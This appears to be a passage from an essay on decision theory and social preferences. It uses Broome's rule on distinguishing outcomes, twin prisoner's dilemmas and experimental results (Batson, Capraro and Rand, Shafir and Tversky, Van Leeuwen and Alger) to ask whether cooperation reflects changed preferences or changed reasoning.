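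In *Weighing Goods* (1991), the philosopher John Broome discusses when two outcomes count as different. In his example, Maurice prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering, which frightens him, and staying at home to visiting Rome, because sightseeing bores him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, so his preferences seem circular. Maurice explains that staying at home is cowardly when the alternative is mountaineering but not when it is Rome, so he is comparing four outcomes, not three. If any difference could make two outcomes distinct, nobody's preferences could count as inconsistent, so Broome allows a distinction only if the difference makes it rational to prefer one outcome to the other.

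Experiments suggest that people make distinctions like Maurice's. *From outcome-based to language-based preferences*, by Capraro, Halpern and Perc, describes an experiment by John List in which one person had $10, another had $5, and the first could give the second up to $5. About 70% gave something. When List also allowed the first person to take $1 from the second, giving nothing became the most common choice, and only 20% took the dollar. Some people who would otherwise have given money apparently felt free to keep it once they could have done something worse. The payoffs from giving nothing are the same in both versions, so a utility function for these people has to depend on what else they could have done. Capraro and colleagues conclude that the problem is with utility functions that depend only on payoffs, and that people may still be maximising expected utility.

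Broome's rule seems to allow the hitchhiker's integrity term, since having betrayed someone is a good reason to like an outcome less. The rule is much harder to square with a CDT agent designed to dislike any act that FDT advises against. Such an agent would leave $1,000 behind when both of Newcomb's boxes are visibly full, and her behavior would look the same as an FDT agent's. But the only reason anyone has offered for preferring $1,000,000 to $1,001,000 in that situation is FDT's own reasoning. Under Broome's rule, she may therefore count an outcome as worse for going against FDT's advice only if FDT is right.

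Schwarz would let people have almost any ultimate desires, so he can't easily rely on Broome here. A more practical criterion might suit him better, namely whether an agent can tell what she wants without first applying a decision theory. The promise-keeper can tell whether she has made a promise without knowing any decision theory, but an agent who dislikes whatever FDT rejects has to work out what FDT recommends before she knows what she dislikes. In the blackmail case, for example, she must check whether the blackmailer's error rate is below 0.1%. She has to do all of an FDT agent's reasoning, including the parts nobody yet knows how to do, so calling the result a desire saves her designer no work.

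### Facing someone who has already defected

A designer could test whether an agent's preferences or her reasoning changed by removing the connection between her choice and the other player's while keeping the payoffs the same. In the twin dilemma with $1,000,000 at stake, for example, the designer could replace the twin with someone who has already defected and would have done so whatever the agent was like. If the agent cooperates, she gets nothing and the defector gets $1,001,000. If she defects, each gets $1,000.

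Against a defector, an agent with a care weight of 0.5 values cooperating at 0.5 × $1,001,000 = $500,500 and defecting at $1,000 + 0.5 × $1,000 = $1,500, so she cooperates. A selfish FDT agent would get nothing by cooperating and $1,000 by defecting, so she defects. Both agents would have cooperated with a twin. This comparison assumes that the defector was not responding to a prediction of how the agent would react. Otherwise, an FDT agent might accept a loss to influence the prediction, as she does when she defies an accurate blackmailer.

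Adding another stranger helps distinguish changed preferences from changed reasoning. This stranger has already cooperated and would have done so whatever the agent was like. The table assumes that each agent knows what she is facing.

| Agent | Twin | Known defector | Known cooperator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish, following CDT | Defects | Defects | Defects |
| Selfish, following EDT or FDT | Cooperates | Defects | Defects |
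| Care weight of 0.5, following CDT | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| Rabin's reciprocator, following CDT | Cooperates if she expects her twin to | Defects | Cooperates |
| Gauthier's constrained maximiser | Cooperates | Defects | Cooperates |

An agent who cooperates with a player known to defect is not just a selfish follower of EDT or FDT. An agent who defects against that player might still care about others conditionally, as Rabin's reciprocator does. Pairing agents with a player known to cooperate distinguishes the reciprocator from selfish EDT and FDT agents, but not from Gauthier's constrained maximiser. The reciprocator and the constrained maximiser differ only in why they act, and the sceptic's worry is hardest to answer in their case.

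Alger and Weibull's moral agent is a difficult case for the test. She gives weight κ to what she would earn if the other player acted as she does. With κ at 0.5, cooperating with the known defector is worth half of $1,000,000, or $500,000, to her, and defecting is worth $1,000. She cooperates, so by this test Alger and Weibull have changed her preferences. That fits their account, in which κ is part of her utility function.

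The result changes if she asks what would happen if everyone followed her whole plan. Suppose a coin flip decides who moves first, and her opponent always defects. If she plans to cooperate when moving first and copy the other player when moving second, she earns $500 on average against this opponent. Two people who both followed that plan would earn $1,000,000 each, so she values it at $500,250, the average of the two amounts. Cooperating unconditionally would earn her nothing against him and $1,000,000 against someone like herself, so she values it at $500,000. She therefore prefers the plan that defects against a known defector. If everyone followed that plan, nobody would defect first, so being willing to defect in response would not reduce anyone's earnings.

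*Estimating Social Preferences and Kantian Morality in Strategic Interactions* (Van Leeuwen and Alger, 2023) uses this version, in which a person judges whole plans, and predicts how several types would play six prisoner's dilemmas where one player moves after seeing the other's choice. Someone with a κ of 0.2 defects against a defector in five of the six games. An altruist who in effect gives a player ahead of her a care weight of 0.25 cooperates with a defector in five. So whether the test classes Alger and Weibull's agent with Schwarz's depends on whether she generalises single acts or whole plans.

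### What people do

Psychologists ran a version of the test on people whose preferences they had tried to change. Batson and Ahmad (2001), in *Empathy‐induced altruism in a prisoner's dilemma II*, told 60 undergraduate women that the other player in a one-shot dilemma had already defected. According to Colman and colleagues, they encouraged some of the women to feel empathy for the other player with news that she had recently been through a painful break-up. Of these women, 45% cooperated, compared with 5% of those given no such encouragement.

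The other player's move was already settled, so cooperating could not be evidence that she would cooperate. Selfish EDT, selfish FDT and constrained maximisation all recommend defecting. The difference is hard to explain unless empathy changed what some of the women wanted, as Schwarz's proposal requires. The experiment cannot show why people cooperate when they don't know the other player's move. It also doesn't show that the women who cooperated wanted the other woman to have the money, since some may have thought it wrong to hurt someone in distress.

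Capraro and Rand (2018), in *Do the Right Thing*, tried to separate concern for payoffs from a wish to do what is right. Participants chose how to divide money between themselves and two other players. An equal division gave everyone 13 cents, while an efficient one gave the chooser 15 cents and the others 23 and 13. For some participants the instructions described the equal division as being nice, and for others the efficient one. The same 498 people also played a prisoner's dilemma in which each could keep 10 cents or give the other player 20.

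| Choice in the division game | Cooperated in the dilemma when equality was "nice" | Cooperated in the dilemma when efficiency was "nice" |
|---|---|---|
| Equal division | 49.1% | 14.5% |
| Efficient division | 22.7% | 36.3% |

People who picked the option with the favourable label cooperated more, whichever division had that label, although the difference in the right-hand column is not significant at the usual level (p = 0.09). A fixed care weight or a fixed taste for equality can't explain this, because relabelling the options didn't change anyone's payoffs. Capraro and Rand infer that cooperators have a general preference for doing what they think is morally right. In a separate study, 80.7% of people said that cooperating in the dilemma was right.

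The dilemma in this study can't show whether morality works as a preference or as a way of reasoning, because nobody knew the other player's move. A follow-up with 379 people gives better evidence. Each person instead decided how much of 10 cents to give to someone who had no choice to make. When the instructions called equality nice, those who had chosen the equal division gave away 40.1% of the money on average, and those who had chosen the efficient one gave 18.7%. Since the recipient made no choice, the giver's decision couldn't be evidence of what the recipient would do, so a selfish follower of EDT would have kept everything. These people seem to have wanted to do the right thing, much as Schwarz's hitchhiker wants to keep her word, though the wording of the instructions strongly affected what they thought was right.

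The best evidence for changed reasoning is Shafir and Tversky's finding, in *Thinking through uncertainty* (1992), that some people cooperate only when they don't know the other player's move. *A Quantum Information Processing Explanation of Disjunction Effects* (Busemeyer, Matthew and Wang, 2006) compares Shafir and Tversky's figures with replications by Croson and by Li and Taplin, and with a new experiment. The table converts the paper's defection rates into cooperation rates.

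| Experiment | Other player defected | Other player cooperated | Other player's move unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shafir and Tversky | 3% | 16% | 37% |
| Croson | 33% | 68% | 70% |
| Li and Taplin | 17% | 34% | 40% |
| Busemeyer and colleagues | 9% | 16% | 34% |

If a CDT agent has a fixed ranking of the four outcomes and defects whenever she knows the other player's move, she will also defect when she doesn't know it, because defecting is dominant for her. In an example from Busemeyer and colleagues, with T = 25, R = 20, P = 10 and S = 5, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 5 and raises the other's by 15, whatever the other does. A CDT agent with a care weight above 1/3 therefore cooperates in all three conditions, and one with a lower weight defects in all three. But a selfish EDT agent who thinks the other player is more than two-thirds likely to choose as she does will cooperate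 only when she doesn't know the other's move.

Shafir and Tversky's own explanation, which they call quasi-magical thinking, is similar. As Busemeyer and colleagues describe it, people suppose that a like-minded opponent will reach the same conclusion, so they compare mutual cooperation with mutual defection. That comparison no longer matters once they know the opponent's move.

There are several reasons not to conclude that these people were following EDT or FDT. The effect is much smaller in two of the replications. In Croson's data, people cooperated almost as often with a known cooperator (68%) as with someone whose move they didn't know (70%), which looks more like reciprocity. Tversky and Shafir found the same pattern in a gamble that involved nobody to care about or resemble. People had equal chances of winning $200 and losing $100, and were then offered the same gamble again. Of those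 who knew they had won, 69% played again, as did 59% of those who knew they had lost, but only 36% of those who didn't yet know the result. Some people may therefore reason badly when they have to consider two possibilities at once.

Busemeyer and colleagues told their 88 participants truthfully that they were playing against computer programs. It would be odd to care about a program's winnings, or to think that a simple program decides as one does oneself, yet the participants cooperated 34% of the time when they didn't know its move. (The "quantum" model in the title of their paper fits these results well, but it uses four adjustable numbers to fit three percentages, and they acknowledge that they don't have enough data to test it rigorously.)

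Van Leeuwen and Alger tried to measure both kinds of motive in the same people. Each of 136 participants played 18 short games in both roles, including six prisoner's dilemmas in which the players moved in turn. Participants said in advance what they would do at every point and what they thought others would do. On average, 31% would cooperate if the first player had cooperated, and 6% if the first player had defected.

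Two pairs of decisions in their data involve exactly the same cost to the second player and the same benefit to the other.

| What cooperating costs her and brings the other player | After cooperation | After defection |
|---|---|---|
| Costs 5 points, brings 55 | 50% | 13% |
| Costs 15 points, brings 65 | 40% | 3% |

If people had fixed care weights, the percentages in each row would be the same. Schwarz's simplest agent, who counts another person's payoff at a constant rate, therefore describes most of these participants poorly. Reciprocity, constrained maximisation or a dislike of falling behind would each explain the difference. Dislike of falling behind would do so because a player who cooperates after cooperation finishes level with the other player, while one who cooperates after defection finishes far behind. The low figures after defection also don't show that people cared nothing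 for each other. In the first row, a care weight had to exceed 1/11 to favour cooperation, but a weight of 0.01 would be enough in the $1,000,000 dilemma.

To distinguish Kantian morality from concern about how money is divided, van Leeuwen and Alger use games in which the first player can either leave both with 30 points or trust the second player. If she trusts him, he can either share, giving both the same amount, or keep 90 and leave her 10. Suppose she is sure that he will keep the money. If she cares only about the division she expects, the amount they would have got by sharing shouldn't affect whether she trusts him. But it should if she asks what would happen if both followed her plan, and she would share in his place. Most participants' choices fitted some Kantian concern. The median κ, which measures the strength of that concern, was 0.10 among the 112 participants whose estimates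 were not extreme. When they sorted people into two or three types, every type combined a Kantian concern with a dislike of being behind, of being ahead, or both.

But, as with Alger and Weibull's formula, a selfish EDT agent who thought her opponent had a 10% chance of copying her plan would make the same choices. Van Leeuwen and Alger point out that such mistaken beliefs enter their formula in a different place from the moral concern, and they account for what each participant said she expected. However, they asked for only one expectation about each decision. A person who follows EDT has two expectations of her opponent, one if she cooperates and another if she defects. To distinguish her from a Kantian, an experimenter would have to ask for both, or pair people with opponents they know to be quite unlike themselves.
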